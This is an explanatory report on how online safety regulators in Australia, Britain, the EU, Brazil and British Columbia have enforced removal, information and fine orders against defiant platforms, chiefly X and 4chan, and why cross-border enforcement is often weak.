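# How online safety regulators have fared against platforms whose owners defy them

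## What online safety regulators can order, and what counts as compliance

An online safety regulator is a public body that enforces duties on internet services to limit illegal or harmful content. Australia has had one since 2015, now called the eSafety Commissioner. Britain gave the job in 2023 to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, supervises the largest platforms there. More than 100,000 companies fall under the British rules, according to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026).

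Many of those companies do what the regulator asks, sometimes after fighting it in court. A few owners have refused in public. The best known is Elon Musk, who bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, but the owners of 4chan (an anonymous message board), Telegram (a messaging app) and Rumble (a video site) have also fought regulators. The outcome depends a good deal on whose approval the authority needs for its strongest measure and on what the company has to lose inside the country.

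### The authorities and their powers

Australia's eSafety Commissioner works under the *Online Safety Act 2021*. The Act's heaviest penalty, for breaching an industry standard or ignoring a direction to follow an industry code, is 30,000 penalty units. Companies face up to five times that amount, which comes to A$49.5 million at the unit value of A$330 that applied from November 2024. Australian law adjusts the unit value from time to time. Only a court can impose the penalty.

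A court must also approve the strongest measure, an order to stop providing the service. The Commissioner can ask the Federal Court for one only if the company has broken the Act's rules on extreme and age-restricted material at least twice in twelve months and the service has become a significant risk to community safety as a result. The order is directed at the company itself, which seems a weakness, because a company abroad that has ignored two notices can ignore a court order too. Australia's powers over third parties are narrower. LexBlog's *Australia takes the international lead in social media regulation* (2022) describes notices that require a search engine to delete a link or an app store to withdraw an app, and blocking notices for material that shows or incites abhorrent violence.

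*Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows, says that Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, without going to court. Ofcom needs a court order for anything stronger. The strongest orders, known as business disruption measures, bind third parties that a service depends on. A service restriction order requires payment firms, advertising networks or search engines to withdraw their support. An access restriction order requires internet providers and app stores to cut off British users, and a court may grant it only if a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm, or probably would not.

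The governing law in the EU is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The European Commission shares enforcement with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators and takes the lead on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to its *Digital Services Act keeping us safe online* (2025). The Commission can fine such a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Article 76* of the DSA adds periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to end an ongoing breach.

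The Commission cannot switch a platform off by itself. Under the DSA's Article 82, *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*, it must exhaust its other powers, then ask the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European seat, which for X is Ireland, to seek a temporary restriction from a court there. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a reprint of the enforcement articles, lists three conditions: the company's management has had the chance to carry out an action plan, the breach still causes serious harm, and it involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The last condition is demanding, and it is hard to see how the breaches behind the Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, could lead to a suspension. That fine was for a misleading checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers.

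Brazil is the exception because the Supreme Court, rather than a regulator, confronted X and Rumble there, so it had no separate judge to persuade. The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 framework law for the internet, provides for fines of up to 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, then suspension, then prohibition. Judges can also impose daily fines to force compliance. A single justice can order a suspension immediately, and a panel of the court reviews it afterwards, as one did with X in 2024.

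### The usual order of escalation

Regulators usually begin by requesting information, since they can rarely prove a breach from outside. In Britain, Ofcom's power to do this comes from section 100 of the Online Safety Act. In October 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to Ofcom's information notices by Meta, TikTok and X (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). The notices had asked, among other things, how many users had seen harmful content. Two of the five grounds for the challenge were that Ofcom had exceeded its powers and that it had made up its mind in advance (Administrative Court Blog, *Information notices under the Online Safety Act*, 2026).

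Ofcom first sends the company a provisional notice with its reasons. After the company replies, Ofcom issues a confirmation decision, which can require specific steps, a fine, or both. The company has at least 28 days to pay, and a daily penalty can be added for as long as the breach lasts. The EU process adds a planning stage after the fine. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix its checkmarks and 90 to submit an action plan on its other breaches. The Commission would then set a deadline and could impose periodic penalties if X missed it.

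Much of the difficulty with fines is in collecting them. Griffiths (2026), who heads online safety at Ofcom, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that by early October 2026 Ofcom had levied 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the money. Most of the early targets were small services based overseas, and Griffiths expects large firms to pay more readily, so these figures are weaker evidence of a general collection problem than they look. Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs if a company has British assets. Otherwise, it has to find people and property abroad and then persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

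The next step up is restricting the service, but an unpaid fine does not automatically lead to that. The British Act lists non-payment as a ground for a business disruption order, but only while the underlying breach continues. A site that blocks British visitors, or adds the age checks Ofcom wanted, can leave its old fine unpaid without risking such an order. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might close this gap.

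Criminal proceedings are formally the last step in enforcement. In Britain, a company or person commits an offence by failing, without reasonable excuse, to comply with the parts of a confirmation decision that concern certain duties to protect children or to deal with child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Elsewhere, prosecutors need not wait for a regulator to finish. French prosecutors charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in 2024 without first going through a series of regulatory notices and fines.

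Even in Britain, enforcement does not always follow this sequence. If the risk of harm is grave enough, Ofcom can apply for a disruption order before issuing any notice. It also settles many issues informally, through letters and meetings, which is quicker but, as Ofcom concedes, works only when services are willing to engage.

### What a state can reach

A state enforces its orders through people and property in its territory. It can question or arrest local staff and freeze a local bank account. It can also forbid local firms to advertise on a platform, tell network operators to block the platform's address, and tell Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores in that country. The British disruption orders rely on these intermediaries, which mostly obey because they have licences, offices and revenue of their own to protect.

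Regulators need the help of foreign courts to reach servers in another country, a company's code, or an owner who stays abroad. Those are the courts of the country where the company is based, which for most of these platforms is the United States. In a 2024 Australian case over a video on X, expert witnesses for both sides agreed that a US court would be highly unlikely to enforce an order to remove the video worldwide. The judge added that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced", in reasons reprinted at length in Hearsay, the journal of Queensland's barristers.

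An American judge has since made a similar point about Britain, remarking that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution (quoted in Byrne 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). The remark was an aside in a case that the court dismissed, and Ofcom had not yet tried to collect in an American court, so Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, goes too far in treating the matter as closed. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has told Parliament that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money.

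Residents can also get around a block by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

An authority's leverage therefore depends heavily on what the company has in the country. Some defiant companies earn money and employ people there. A large fine is a real threat to them because they can lose their bank balance or advertising business, and a manager can be detained. Others have nothing there. 4chan told the American court that it had "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad". A fine against a company like that has little effect beyond publicity, and blocking is about the only option left.

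Companies can move from one group to the other. X closed its Brazilian office during its dispute with the Supreme Court. According to Griffiths, some of the services that Ofcom pursues deliberately incorporated where company registers reveal little. To counter this, some authorities demand a local legal representative, a person or firm in the country who can receive orders and answer for the company. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* warns that the regulator may hold another company in the same corporate group liable for a breach.

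### Four tests of compliance

When a regulator announces that a platform has complied, it may mean procedural or substantive compliance. Procedural compliance means answering, paying or appointing a representative as ordered. Substantive compliance means changing the service in a way that reduces the harm the order targeted. A company can do one without the other, for example by paying a fine in full but leaving the service unchanged, or by refusing to pay but quietly fixing the problem.

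Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026, transcript). By that standard the early results are mixed. Ofcom reports that nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain now have age checks. But it also found that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties to protect children took effect, a finding cited in November by the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Nine months is a short time, and an average over all services cannot show whether any one of them improved. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat risk assessments and age checks as the outcome.

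Cases can also be compared by whether the platform makes a change locally or worldwide. The usual local change is geoblocking, which hides content or a feature from users in one country while leaving it available elsewhere. This is often all the law requires, so it should not always count as a failure. British confirmation decisions can cover only how a service operates in the United Kingdom or affects users there, and Ofcom stresses in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A worldwide change goes beyond what Ofcom can order, and it also prevents users from using a VPN to get around the restriction.

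Compliance may also be temporary. Howse (2026) reports on a British enforcement programme against sites that host material on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and graphic violence. Seven sites blocked British visitors, two introduced effective age checks, and three received warning letters after failing to engage. The seven that blocked visitors have ended their breach, and most British users can no longer see the material. But these sites could lift their blocks at any time, and Ofcom would have to start again, because a court can make a disruption order only against an ongoing breach. Griffiths has asked for orders that Ofcom could obtain in advance for such cases, and for "dynamic" orders that extend to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing.

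### When defiance pays

A simple rule captures much of a company's choice. Let C be the cost of complying, F the fine, p the chance that the authority actually collects it, V the value of the national market to the company, and q the chance of losing that market. The company gains by defying when

C > (p × F) + (q × V)

In an example with invented numbers, complying would cost a platform £10 million. Refusing carries a 10% chance of paying a £50 million fine, an expected cost of £5 million, and a 1% chance of losing a £200 million market through suspension, which adds £2 million. The expected cost of defiance is therefore £7 million, so the platform does better by refusing. Doubling the fine would raise that cost to £12 million and make compliance cheaper. Raising the chance of suspension from 1% to 3% would also make compliance cheaper, because defiance would then cost £11 million in expectation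 even with the original fine.

If a company has no assets and hardly any revenue in the country, p and V are both near zero. The right-hand side then stays small however large the fine is, and may stay small even if a block is certain. Byrne writes that 4chan has already "priced in" a British block, as the rule would predict.

The rule leaves out a good deal. It gives compliance a single cost, but in practice a company can look for the cheapest step that ends the pressure, often a geoblock or a payment. It also omits precedent. Giving way in one country may bring the same demand from ten others, so the true C can be much larger than the engineering bill. The rule doesn't cover prison sentences, which fall on a person and not on the company's accounts. The home government, that of the country where the company has its headquarters, main assets and leadership, can also lower p and q by threatening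 the regulator's country.

The rule also assumes that the owner is motivated by money. An owner with political motives may value refusing to comply for its own sake, and accept a loss that an owner concerned only with money would not. It is therefore risky to infer from one act of defiance that the penalties were too low.

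## Orders to remove content, and whether they reach beyond the country

A removal notice is a legal order requiring a service to take down specified content. X obeys most such orders in some form, and its best-known disputes over them have been about whether they apply outside the country that issued them. When one country objects to a post, a platform can geoblock it there or delete it for everyone. The leading dispute over which the law requires followed a stabbing in a Sydney church in 2024.

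### The Wakeley video

On the evening of 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. The bishop survived, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Staff of Australia's eSafety Commissioner emailed X the same day. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), a representative replied that X was aware of the situation and that eSafety should use X's form for legal requests. eSafety did so, heard nothing further, and on 16 April issued a removal notice listing the web addresses of 65 posts containing the video.

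A company normally has 24 hours to comply with a notice of this kind under Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*. eSafety said in a public statement that the maximum penalty at the time was A$782,500 for each day of non-compliance. The maximum has since risen with the value of the penalty unit. In a notice reproduced in its *LOG 148 Document Set* (2026), eSafety warned the recipient of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

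Most companies acted without a formal notice. eSafety later said that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok quickly made the video inaccessible on their platforms, while Meta received a notice on the same day as X and responded to the regulator's satisfaction. eSafety also lists Telegram among the companies that complied. X agreed only to geoblock the 65 posts.

eSafety went to the Federal Court, where Justice Kennett heard an urgent application on 22 April. X's barrister appeared by video link without formal instructions. Kennett ordered X to hide the posts within 24 hours behind a warning that no user, in any country, could click past. X did not obey. He extended the order on 24 April because X wanted more time to prepare its evidence, and when the parties returned on 10 May the posts were still visible abroad and to Australians using a VPN. On 13 May he refused to extend the order again.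 X had disobeyed a court for about three weeks, and no court penalised it for doing so.

The regulator dropped the case on 5 June, saying it wanted to focus on a separate challenge X had brought in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the decision to issue the notice on its merits. InnovationAus' *eSafety Commissioner ditches legal fight with X* reports that the court had let two American digital rights groups join the case days earlier. In October the two sides agreed to end the tribunal case too, and eSafety said it preferred to wait for a government review of the Act. As a result, no court or tribunal gave a final ruling on whether the video met the legal test for removal, or on what X had to do about it.

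### What "all reasonable steps" required

Kennett based the refusal on the wording of the Act. Section 109 lets the Commissioner demand that a platform take "all reasonable steps" towards removing material. She can choose the material, but not how widely it must be removed. Kennett therefore had to decide what removal meant, and then which steps towards it were reasonable.

X first argued that the notice was invalid because the official who issued it had noted that the police called the attack terrorism. X considered this irrelevant to whether the video was too violent for Australia's film classification rules. Kennett saw merit in this argument but thought the official could properly consider the police's description when deciding whether to use her power at all. He also accepted that people could reasonably disagree about whether such a short clip was too violent under those rules. For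 the interim ruling, though, he treated the notice as valid.

Kennett's interpretation of removal favoured eSafety. Under the Act, a platform has removed material when no user in Australia can access it. Kennett took "in Australia" to mean physically there, which includes a person in Australia who reaches X through a VPN server in Singapore. The geoblock therefore did not completely remove the 65 posts, and neither side disputed that only worldwide action would stop every user in Australia from opening them.

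eSafety lost on the word "reasonable". Deleting the posts would have been a reasonable thing for X to choose, since other platforms had done it and no American law prevented it. But Kennett held that this was the wrong test. A notice binds a company regardless of its own preferences, so what matters is which steps it is reasonable to *require*. That can depend on expense, technical difficulty, the time available and the interests of other people. The parties' disagreement was about the last of these, because the other people were X's users in the rest of the world.

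Kennett relied on the comity of nations, the respect that states owe to each other's authority. Australian courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate matters that properly belong to another country unless it clearly says so. A worldwide removal order would have let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see on X, including people with no connection to Australia. The Act covers conduct outside the country, but Kennett read that provision as making a company liable for failing to take a reasonable step abroad, without settling which steps are reasonable. He found no clear words giving the Commissioner a worldwide power, and concluded on the arguments so far that her case would fail at trial.

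Kennett would have refused the order anyway. In his view, an interim order with worldwide effect needs strong prospects of success, strong evidence of likely harm and good reason to think it will work. The video was available on other sites, though harder to find there, and the experts on both sides doubted that an American court would enforce the order. Kennett answered the suggestion that an unenforceable order might still educate or deter by saying that X's "amenability to education and deterrence might be thought to be open to doubt".

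Kennett decided only that X did not have to remove the material worldwide. He did not rule out that X had to do something between geoblocking and worldwide removal. Alice Dawkins of Reset.Tech Australia describes the ruling more broadly in the Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case*, as holding that geoblocking is a reasonable step. She also points out that the legal category, "class 1 material", includes child sexual abuse material, so the same reasoning might obstruct orders to delete that too. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, because such material is illegal almost everywhere and few governments would object to its deletion. But her concern is fair in one respect, because Kennett's reasoning was partly about who gets to decide.

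### Does a VPN defeat a geoblock?

eSafety's main objection to the geoblock was that anyone in Australia with a VPN could get around it. As a reply to the claim that X had removed the video, this is correct, and Kennett accepted that a significant number of Australians use VPNs.

The use of VPNs to get around a geoblock is a weaker argument for worldwide deletion. eSafety said it wanted to stop the footage going viral and was especially concerned about how easily children could find it. A geoblock does much to achieve this, because it hides the posts from everyone whose connection looks Australian. Some people who keep a VPN on for other reasons could still have come across the video by accident, though it is hard to say how many did. Anyone using a VPN to look for the video could probably have found it elsewhere even if X had deleted it.

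According to iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*, the regulator had floated blocking access to X through VPNs, which may have been a middle course. But a VPN hides the information X would need to tell an Australian user from a Canadian one, so X would have had to shut out VPN users everywhere or rely on other clues, such as the phone number on an account. Every version of the order that eSafety asked for in court applied to all users, so Kennett never had to consider such a compromise.

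People can use VPNs to get around any geoblock, so if that were enough to justify worldwide removal, any country could demand the worldwide removal of anything it banned. Kennett mentioned the fear that less benign governments would use such a power. The VPN argument is more persuasive when content does harm by being available at all, as intimate images do.

### The video after the case, and later Australian notices

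X's geoblock left the Wakeley video viewable in other countries. On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, a 17-year-old in England, searched X for it six minutes before leaving home (The Independent, *X boss explains why ‘horrific’ video viewed by Axel Rudakubana wasn’t removed*). He then murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. The video was still accessible in Britain when ministers later wrote to technology companies asking them to remove it, according to the BBC's *Remove videos seen by Southport killer, Cooper says*. An X executive told the public inquiry into the murders that removing the video would be "tyrannical overreach".

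eSafety had warned that footage like this could inspire copycats, and the Southport attack makes that warning look well founded. It is not good evidence that the video caused the attack, since Rudakubana had presumably made his plans before those last few minutes. Nor does it tell us anything about VPNs, because X had not blocked the posts in Britain and he did not need one. But it does expose a weakness of removal country by country. The Australian notice protected nobody in Britain, and British ministers were still asking for removal months after the murders, not ordering it.

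Australia's regulator has since lost several disputes over whether it could act against content at all, rather than over whether its removal orders applied abroad.

One removal notice concerned a post on X by Christopher Elston, a Canadian campaigner known as Billboard Chris, which eSafety had classed as cyber abuse. X refused to remove the post and later geoblocked it in Australia, according to *Free Speech Victory in Australia for Billboard Chris* by ADF International, an advocacy group that coordinated Elston's own challenge. The Administrative Review Tribunal set the notice aside on 1 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Review Tribunal issued ruling in cyber-abuse classification under Online Safety Act*. It did so because it was not satisfied that Elston had intended the post to cause serious harm, according to Sinha (2025), *X wins free speech case against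 Australian regulator's social-media post removal order*.

In another case, eSafety sent X an informal "complaint alert" instead of a formal notice, asking the company to check whether a post by a user named Baumgarten broke X's own rules. The tribunal found that this amounted to a decision to give a removal notice, and set that decision aside in February 2025, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Appeal*. eSafety appealed. The Full Federal Court held that, on the facts the tribunal had found, the tribunal was entitled to hear Baumgarten's challenge, according to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings. One of the judges was inclined to think that the regulator may still send requests with no immediate legal effect. Even so, the result is awkward for eSafety, because most companies had complied with informal requests after the Wakeley attack.

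After Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, was killed in September 2025, Australia's Classification Board refused to classify footage of the killing, which allowed eSafety to order platforms to geoblock it (Aaj English TV, *Australia allows X users to view Charlie Kirk’s shooting footage after appeal*, 2025). eSafety had called geoblocking inadequate in 2024. X asked for a review, and in December a majority of the review board moved the footage to R18+, an adult rating. Firstpost reported that the majority thought a more explicit version, or one with different editing or commentary, might have justified a refusal. The minority saw the post as a clip made for sharing, probably for entertainment or personal gain.

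Calling X's conduct in these later cases defiance would overstate it. Companies have a legal right to ask for a review of a removal notice, and X did so and won. Its A$650,000 penalty in Australia came from a separate dispute over incomplete answers about child abuse material.

### British Columbia's penalty for geoblocking

British Columbia's *Intimate Images Protection Act* is worded more explicitly than Australia's law. It lets the Canadian province's Civil Resolution Tribunal order a platform to remove and delete an intimate image shared without consent. The tribunal made such an order in March 2025 for a woman it calls TR. In mid-April, X geoblocked the image across all of Canada because it cannot block by province. One account kept reposting the image, and X promptly blocked each new copy that TR reported but did not delete them.

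In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025), vice-chair Eric Regehr imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000. The rules allow up to C$5,000 a day, and Regehr counted 92 days of non-compliance, so a daily rate of less than C$1,100 was enough to reach the maximum. X had argued that a province cannot control what people see elsewhere. Regehr treated this as a constitutional objection, which the tribunal has no power to decide, so he had to presume the law was valid. He found that X had not complied because he had ordered it to remove the image and it had done less than that.

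Regehr also criticised geoblocking more harshly than eSafety had, calling it "really not a solution at all" because a block in one country leaves most of the world able to see the image. Part of the harm to a person in TR's position is knowing that people can see it. This objection applies even if nobody in Canada uses a VPN to get around the block.

X asked the province's Supreme Court to review the decision, saying in its petition that it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada, as CFJC Today reported. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was "deeply disturbed" by the challenge (Government of British Columbia (2025)). Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* distinguishes whether Canada may demand worldwide removal from whether a decently run platform should delete such an image anyway, so X could have a good answer to the first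 question but a poor one to the second.

Meanwhile TR applied for a second C$100,000 penalty because the image was still up. Regehr dismissed her application on 2 November 2026. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that X had submitted far more evidence than the first time, including an American legal expert's opinion that the image would be lawful in the United States and that courts there had refused to enforce Canadian orders about online content. Regehr found that X had still not met the strict terms of the order. But he now accepted that it had made "every reasonable effort" by geoblocking, because comity may limit how far a provincial law applies abroad. His reasons closely resemble Kennett's.

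News reports differ on what this means for the original penalty. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Regehr reversed it. According to Steacy, whose account is fuller and more likely to be right, Regehr refused a further penalty, and there is still no published decision on X's court challenge to the first one.

X also asked the tribunal to make TR pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000, but Regehr declined. The fees were higher than the penalty X was trying to avoid, and deleting the image would have cost almost nothing, so X was probably not trying to save money. It more plausibly wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other governments.

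### Courts that have allowed worldwide orders

Other courts have been more willing to issue orders that apply abroad. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, despite Google's objection to the order's reach. Equustek, a small technology firm, had accused that company of selling copies of its products, and an order covering only Canada had failed to stop the harm. A federal court in California later blocked enforcement of the worldwide order in the United States.

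Regehr decided in 2025 that this precedent did not apply. The order against Google came from a court using its broad, judge-made power to grant fair remedies, while his tribunal has only the powers the legislature gave it.

Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post about her, along with copies of it. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's e-commerce rules do not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law. The court did not say that national courts should make such orders, or that other countries would have to honour them.

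These decisions conflict with Kennett's less than they seem to. Equustek relied on commercial rights that most countries recognise in some form, and it could show that a national order had already failed. eSafety relied on a statute that defines removal by reference to users in Australia, and the video was lawful in the country where X is based. A parliament could write worldwide removal into law, but the British Columbian case suggests that this may not be enough, because a tribunal can still consider comity when deciding whether to punish a company for disobeying.

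Google also had a large Canadian business to protect, which gave it a reason to obey the Supreme Court's order that a platform with nothing in Canada would not have had.

### How often X complies

Open refusal is unusual even for X. In its transparency report for the first half of 2024, the company said it had complied with roughly 70% of legal removal requests worldwide. The news site Rest of World had earlier counted 971 requests from governments and courts in X's disclosures to a public database for the first six months of Musk's ownership. X had complied in full with 808 of them, or 83%. Turkey sent the most requests.

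Just before Turkey's elections in May 2023, Twitter restricted some posts there at the government's demand. Musk defended the decision by saying that Turkey would otherwise have throttled the whole service. Turkish authorities could do that quickly and had done it before, whereas Australia's Commissioner would have needed a court order against X itself, after repeated breaches. X has also blocked posts in India while challenging the country's removal system in court.

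Compliance in these figures mostly means geoblocking, which is X's usual response when a post breaks a country's law but not its own rules. Worldwide deletion is less common. eSafety noted that X had told the European Commission it acted on 226,000 items after reports of illegality, and that 40,000 items were "globally deleted". If the second figure is part of the first, X deleted about 18% of those items everywhere. The company has said that it removes illegal content, including terrorist content, under its own policies, so it can delete posts worldwide and does not object to doing so in principle. In the Wakeley case, it refused to do so on an Australian official's order.

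A compliance rate also gives every request the same weight. X could hide a thousand posts by counterfeiters, refuse to hide one by an opposition leader, and still have a high rate, so a high rate does not show that X complies with the requests governments care about most.

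## Demands for information and fines: X in Australia, 4chan in Britain

A company can partly comply with a removal order by hiding a post in one country, or with a demand for information by answering only some of the questions. X did the latter in Australia, and the dispute over the unanswered questions lasted more than three years. 4chan answered none of Ofcom's questions. Ofcom has since fined it more than half a million pounds, and 4chan had paid none of it by late October 2026.

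### One Australian notice, from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. a transparency notice, an order under Australian law to report what a service does about a given harm. The questions were about how the company dealt with child sexual exploitation and abuse material from 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023. Musk had owned the company for the last three months of that period. eSafety put similar questions to several other large technology companies at the time, according to its *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*.

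In March 2023 Twitter, Inc., a Delaware company, merged into X Corp., a Nevada company. X never fully answered the questions. It argued that it had no duty to, because eSafety had given the notice to Twitter, Inc., which had ceased to exist. eSafety warned that if the court accepted this, foreign companies might be able to escape Australian obligations by merging. That worry seems fair, because most large platforms belong to foreign groups, which can usually merge two of their own companies without much trouble.

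Justice Michael Wheelahan of the Federal Court rejected X's argument in October 2024. X appealed, but the Full Court dismissed every ground in July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. X had to pay the regulator's costs both times. These rulings established that X had to answer. eSafety had brought a separate case seeking a penalty for X's failure to do so, which ended in May 2026 when Wheelahan ordered X to pay A$650,000, an amount both sides had agreed on. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, reports that X also had to pay A$100,000 in legal costs.

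It therefore took 20 months to get a first ruling that X had to answer, 29 months to defeat the appeal and 39 months to get a penalty. Wheelahan said the penalty should be near the maximum so that it was "not simply a cost of doing business", but for a company of X's size it looks like exactly that. The penalty and costs together come to about A$19,000 for each month of delay. The penalty alone is less than the A$782,500 that eSafety said X could face for each day it ignored the notice about the Wakeley video. Since Wheelahan was already close to the maximum, the problem is the limit set by the Act.

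eSafety did not say, when it announced the penalty, whether X had paid or had supplied the missing answers. Payment seems likely, because a company has little reason to agree to a sum that it intends to withhold. Whether X ever answered is much less certain. Even complete answers would now describe how Twitter dealt with abuse material more than three years ago, before many of the changes that Musk made. So although eSafety won at every stage, X's delay defeated much of the purpose of asking. The regulator's more lasting gain is the precedent, since other companies can no longer expect a merger to cancel a notice.

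### X's win over the messaging standard

X did better when it disputed which set of rules applied to it. Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* divides the online industry into sections, each with its own code or standard. The Relevant Electronic Services Standard sets rules for how messaging, email and gaming services deal with material such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content. X's users can send each other messages, so eSafety treated X as a messaging service as well as a social network. X's lawyers warned in December 2024 that the company might sue over this, and it sued in May 2025.

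Justice Elizabeth Raper ruled for X in August 2026. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026) summarises the decision as meaning that a platform cannot belong to two categories at once. Raper found that the Act relies on "siloed characterisations" of services. Both parties agreed that X was a social media service, and the industry, including X, had helped to write a code for such services. If eSafety could add a standard designed for a different part of the industry, it could bypass the consultation that the Act requires for codes.

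X's obligations are now lighter, but the social media code still binds it. Platforms consider the messaging standard more burdensome in some respects. Raper did not grant X's request to strike down that standard, so eSafety can still use it against other services, such as Telegram, which it sued a few weeks before the ruling for allegedly failing to detect and remove terrorist videos (according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026)). The maximum penalty in that case is A$54.6 million. Telegram might now argue that its large public channels make it a social network too, and Raper's decision does not settle which category it belongs in.

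eSafety said it would consider its next steps, and it remains unclear whether it appealed. In any case, X's conduct in this dispute was not defiance. It told the regulator in advance that it disagreed, went to court and won after about fifteen months.

### 4chan and Ofcom

Ofcom offered 4chan an introductory meeting on 27 March 2025 and again on 8 April, but 4chan did not reply, according to *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Katten. On 14 April Ofcom sent 4chan a formal notice requiring a copy of its illegal content risk assessment, a written record of how likely users are to come across illegal material on a service. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* required every service that carries users' posts to have one by 16 March.

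4chan had still not answered on 10 June, when Ofcom opened an investigation. It also ignored a second notice, which asked for its qualifying worldwide revenue. Ofcom considers a service's turnover when it sets a fine, so it needed this figure to fine 4chan appropriately.

Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 13 August 2025, and two weeks later 4chan sued it in an American court. On 13 October Ofcom confirmed a fine of £20,000, the first under the Act, plus £100 for each further day without an answer. It capped the daily penalty at 60 days, and 4chan incurred the full £6,000.

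4chan mainly argued that Ofcom had no authority over an American company without premises or staff in Britain. Ofcom replied that the Act applies to any service with a significant number of British users. 4chan's own data showed that 7% of its users were in Britain, its second-largest national audience. 4chan also appealed to the First Amendment, the American constitutional protection of free speech, but Ofcom rejected this because the amendment restrains the American government and not foreign regulators. Ofcom's reasoning is a good defence of its power to impose a fine, but it doesn't help Ofcom collect one in the United States.

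On 19 March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaches of its safety duties, the largest part of it for letting children reach pornography without age checks. Ofcom gave 4chan until 2 April to fix each breach, after which daily penalties could run until 1 June, according to its running record of the case, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025).

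| Breach | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Most the daily penalty could add over 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring two information requests (October 2025) | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| No effective age checks (March 2026) | £450,000 | £500 | £30,000 |
| No adequate risk assessment (March 2026) | £50,000 | £200 | £12,000 |
| No explanation in its terms of service of how it protects users from illegal content (March 2026) | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
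| Total | £540,000 | | £54,000 |

If 4chan let every daily penalty run for its full term, it owes £594,000. The daily penalties add only a tenth to the fixed fines, and they stop after 60 days, so a company that holds out longer faces no further charge. Ofcom considered the cap on the first daily penalty proportionate to the breach. That may be right for a company that answers late, but a cap makes a daily penalty much less useful against one that never intends to answer.

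Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, replied to the March fine with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster. In an accompanying statement, quoted in City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*, he argued that 4chan operates only in the United States and breaks no law there. In July Ofcom sent payment details for the £520,000, and Byrne replied with another hamster picture, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. In October he still called the fines unenforceable. Nothing reported by early December suggests that 4chan has paid, added age checks or blocked British visitors.

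The case has not taken up much of Ofcom's staff time. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, puts the effort at between 0.9 and 2.6 full-time equivalents a month from July 2025 to March 2026. Ofcom would not disclose the total cost, which includes legal fees. It had taken legal advice on whether it could collect fines from foreign companies with no British assets, but it held no risk assessment or strategy document on the question.

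### Collecting the money in the United States

4chan says it has no assets in Britain, so to collect a fine Ofcom would have to ask an American court to recognise a British judgment.

The federal court that dismissed 4chan's lawsuit mentioned two obstacles to this. First, American courts are reluctant to enforce judgments that conflict with the US Constitution. The court's example was *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*, a 1995 decision in which an American judge refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. Second, American courts do not have to enforce foreign *penal* judgments, meaning ones that punish a wrong against the state, even when those judgments don't conflict with the Constitution.

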